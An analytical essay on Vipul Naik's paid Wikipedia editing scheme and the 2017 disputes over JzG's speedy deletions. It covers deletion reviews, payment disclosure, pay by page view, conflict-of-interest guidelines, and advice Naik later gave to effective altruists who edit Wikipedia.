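JzG's preference for starting again is reasonable up to a point. Boastful adjectives are easy to cut, but an editor repairing a slanted article also has to work out what the writer left out, which the text doesn't show. Still, the deletion looks like a weak use of G11. "Some" puffery falls well short of unambiguous advertising, and G11 applies to the content of the page, not the writer's conflict of interest. Stewart was reporting JzG's view second-hand and may have softened it. Even so, the deletion removed other people's writing along with the sponsored work, because Rice had mostly updated an existing article.

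Two editors, Inlinetext and Doc James, voted in the review to delete the article. Stewart objected on 10 March that this was not an available vote, and said that anyone who wanted the article gone but did not think it met G11 should vote to list it for an ordinary deletion discussion. He had a point, because the review was about whether JzG could skip that discussion, and an editor could dislike the article and still think JzG could not. On 11 March the editor K.Bog posted 19 links, probably to coverage of GiveWell. On 14 March Stewart suggested closing the review, and someone had closed it by 18 March.

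### The company timelines

JzG had also deleted several timelines about technology companies. On 18 March Kingsindian, another editor, asked for a review of the Twitter timeline and listed five others, about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat and LinkedIn. By then the conflict-of-interest noticeboard had a section on many similar articles.

Kingsindian argued that speedy deletion was for unambiguous cases and that this was not one. At least two other administrators, Anachronist and DGG, had already told JzG that the timelines were not plainly promotional. JzG had declined to restore them and sent Kingsindian to deletion review. Kingsindian said it would be fine to put the timelines through an ordinary deletion discussion instead.

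Kingsindian seems to have been right about G11. If two administrators do not see a page as an advertisement, it is hardly unambiguous advertising. It is also unclear whom the timelines were advertising for, since nobody has shown that Twitter or Facebook paid for anything. Some of the six may not have been sponsored. In his April 2016 post, Naik credited Chen with the Instagram and LinkedIn timelines, but Naik himself had written timelines of technology companies, unpaid, in 2014.

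On 29 March, after the review of the Twitter timeline had closed, an editor called Cunard opened another for timelines that Kingsindian had not listed. Cunard notified Premeditated Chaos, a second administrator who had deleted some of them, and recommended restoring the pages because the earlier discussion had shown that the speedy deletions were controversial. Cunard also asked for the timelines' deleted talk pages to be restored. A talk page is one of the three places where a paid writer can disclose a payment, so deleting it hides any disclosure there from everyone except administrators.

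It is unclear how the three reviews ended. GiveWell did get an article again, but this does not show that Stewart won, because somebody may have written a new one, as JzG had wanted. Rice's article on the Open Philanthropy Project also disappeared for a time. An editor merged it into the GiveWell article in early 2017, and it returned later. The editor argued that the article had hardly any well-sourced material of its own, and did not mention money.

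### Where the payments were disclosed

Naik's best defence is that he hid nothing, since he had published the names and payments himself.

Naik's portal was not on Wikipedia, however, so it could not replace the contractors' own notices. Using it could also be risky for editors because of the clash between disclosure and the ban on outing, which The Signpost had described in 2016. A volunteer who copied a contractor's real name from Naik's website to a noticeboard might have faced the same accusation that got Jytdog blocked that summer, even though the name was already public.

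If the contractors posted no such notices, they broke the terms of use. But a missing notice is easy to add, and an editor can't tell from its absence whether a timeline of malaria is accurate.

### Paying by the page view

The page-view payments were probably not as bad as they look. Of the contracts Naik describes, only Chen's included them. Naik also mentions a cap on Chen's total pay under the grant, and says that Wikipedia page views brought in too little to reach it.

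This kind of pay doesn't reward flattery either. Chen would have earned at least as much from a scandal at Uber as from a successful product launch.

The less obvious problem is that the writer keeps a stake in the article after finishing it. Once Chen had been paid his $60 for the Reddit timeline, he would keep that fee even if editors deleted the page, but his income from its views would stop. A writer paid by views has a financial reason to oppose deletion, and other editors in a deletion discussion would want to know that.

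### A cause but no client

The 2024 version of Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline states that any outside relationship can create a conflict, and that people with one are sometimes unaware of how much it affects their editing. Naik's confidence that he had no conflicts is therefore only weak evidence that he had none.

The objection is stronger for some articles than for others. It is hard to see why anyone would slant a timeline of cholera, but GiveWell was one of the best-known organisations in Naik's own movement. Even if every article written under his offer to cover organisations that GiveWell had considered were neutral, Wikipedia would still have ended up with better coverage of charities that effective altruists had looked at than of similar ones they had not.

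Recruiting on the Forum made this harder to correct, because it brought in people who shared Naik's values, and he reviewed their drafts himself. If the writer and the reviewer both assume that a charity is excellent, neither is likely to notice that the article assumes it too.

Not all the advice on the Forum was partisan. One commenter warned people against writing about their own employers. Another explained that Wikipedia was moving away from separate criticism sections and toward including criticism throughout an article. A volunteer reviewer would have given much the same advice, although nobody on the Forum had the authority to enforce it.

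### The text or the editor

Many Wikipedia editors would have said that none of this matters if the articles are good. In *Requests for comment/Paid editing*, the record of an old debate open to all editors, an editor called Rootology argued that motives are unimportant and that paid work is fine if the content follows policy. This statement drew 102 votes of support, more than any other, but few other statements directly supported paid editing, and the debate ended without a clear consensus.

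G11 fits Rootology's view because it applies to a page's content. JzG could reasonably have used the payments to decide which pages to check, but payment does not make a table of dates an advertisement.

The argument for scrutinizing the arrangement is mostly about volunteers' time. Checking an article against its sources is slow, and a volunteer who finds a slant in two articles commissioned by the same person has reason to be wary of the next twenty. The volunteers doing this work were unpaid, unlike Naik's contractors. This is a good reason to ask paid writers to submit drafts for review, or to discuss a batch of doubtful articles together, but a much weaker reason to delete the articles without discussion.

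### The rules after 2017

Within a year, an arbitration case about Salvidrim!, an administrator who had edited for pay, gave some support to people who wanted to judge the arrangement. Jytdog (2018) wrote in The Signpost that the case was about Salvidrim!'s conduct, though many people had taken it for a ruling on whether administrators may edit commercially. Jytdog was most surprised by a principle in the decision that editors need to disclose their conflicts of interest properly if Wikipedia is to be neutral. Rootology had treated the writer's motives and the quality of the text as separate matters, but under this principle a fair-minded article does not excuse a writer who does not disclose being paid.

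The case did not settle whether administrators could use their special powers in disclosed paid work. Editors debated the question publicly twice, and by 2024 the guideline prohibited this use.

That change has a clear origin other than Naik's scheme, whose paid side is not known to have involved administrators' powers. The origin of the requirement for paid editors to keep a visible list of their paid contributions is less clear. Such a list would have helped anyone looking into Naik's contractors. But the same passage asks for links to the outside accounts through which an editor finds paid work, which sounds more like a response to freelancers on job sites than to a group of acquaintances and Forum readers. No direct evidence connects either rule to the events of March 2017.

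### What Naik told later editors

Effective altruists took up the subject again in late 2021, when a long post on the Forum urged them to edit Wikipedia. Its author argued that articles have many readers, who tend to trust them, and that important ones are often incomplete or out of date. Editors should choose articles carefully, the author wrote, because improving one could be worth a hundred or even a thousand times as much as improving another. The author warned against using Wikipedia for promotion, and explained in a footnote that paid editing was not banned but attracted suspicion and extra scrutiny, which made Wikipedia a better opportunity for volunteers than for paid staff.

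One commenter brought up Naik's scheme and worried that another organised effort would use up more goodwill. The commenter thought "never pay people" might be one lesson, but probably not the only one. The author agreed and recommended avoiding paid editing, respecting Wikipedia's norms and looking for real gaps to fill.

Naik thought the post was too reverent toward Wikipedia's rules and too ready to assume that editors applied them fairly. In his experience, many of the rules made sense in theory, as in other bureaucracies, but people often applied them badly and quickly, with little chance to recover. He said his views came from years of editing and only partly from the 2017 dispute.

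He advised keeping copies of articles. He and Rice had set up automatic backups of the articles they worked on, and also saved copies by hand when they edited. They still almost lost several articles in the mass deletions, but managed to retrieve them. He warned that an editor might work for years without trouble until somebody became suspicious and people started going through everything the editor had written. These opponents would probably have more time than the editor and know Wikipedia's procedures better.

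He also thought that some natural defences would backfire. An editor who cited a good cause or the articles' readership would only appear to have a greater conflict of interest. Recruiting people outside Wikipedia could bring accusations of canvassing, which means rounding up supporters to sway a discussion. Naik had advertised for writers, not votes, so his two Forum posts alone would not justify that charge, but a suspicious editor might understandably make it.

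Naik's account is useful for understanding how he experienced the dispute, but it is one-sided as a judgement on Wikipedia because it hardly addresses whether the editors who objected had a case. He considered some kinds of work fairly safe, including substantial edits in obscure areas such as higher mathematics, where hostile editors were unlikely to notice them. Working unnoticed may protect an honest writer from unfair attack, but it would also protect a dishonest one, and editors who police conflicts of interest cannot easily tell them apart.

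Other readers of the post took a more visible approach and proposed a WikiProject on effective altruism, a group whose members coordinate their editing on Wikipedia itself. The proposal passed. The project's members are volunteers, and anyone can read their plans.

### Paid translators

The Open Knowledge Association has gone back to paying people openly, but for translation. In a later comment under *Looking for Wikipedia article writers*, its founder described it as similar to Naik's project. It hires translators in countries where living costs are low and trains them to use Wikipedia. At the time of the comment, it had the equivalent of ten full-time workers, who had translated a couple of hundred articles in a few months. The founder offered to have them translate articles about effective altruism too.

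Wikipedia's editors at first objected to this scheme too. Its founder said that more transparency and more thorough checks of the translations had seemed to help. That is an early assessment from someone with a stake in the scheme, but the model does avoid some of Naik's difficulties. Translators start from an article that volunteers have already had the chance to challenge, and they have less freedom over what to include. However, whoever chooses the articles still decides which subjects get attention, and an article acceptable in one language may not meet another edition's standard for notability. Translation also adds a weakness of its own, since readers who know only one of the two languages cannot easily check the translation against the original.
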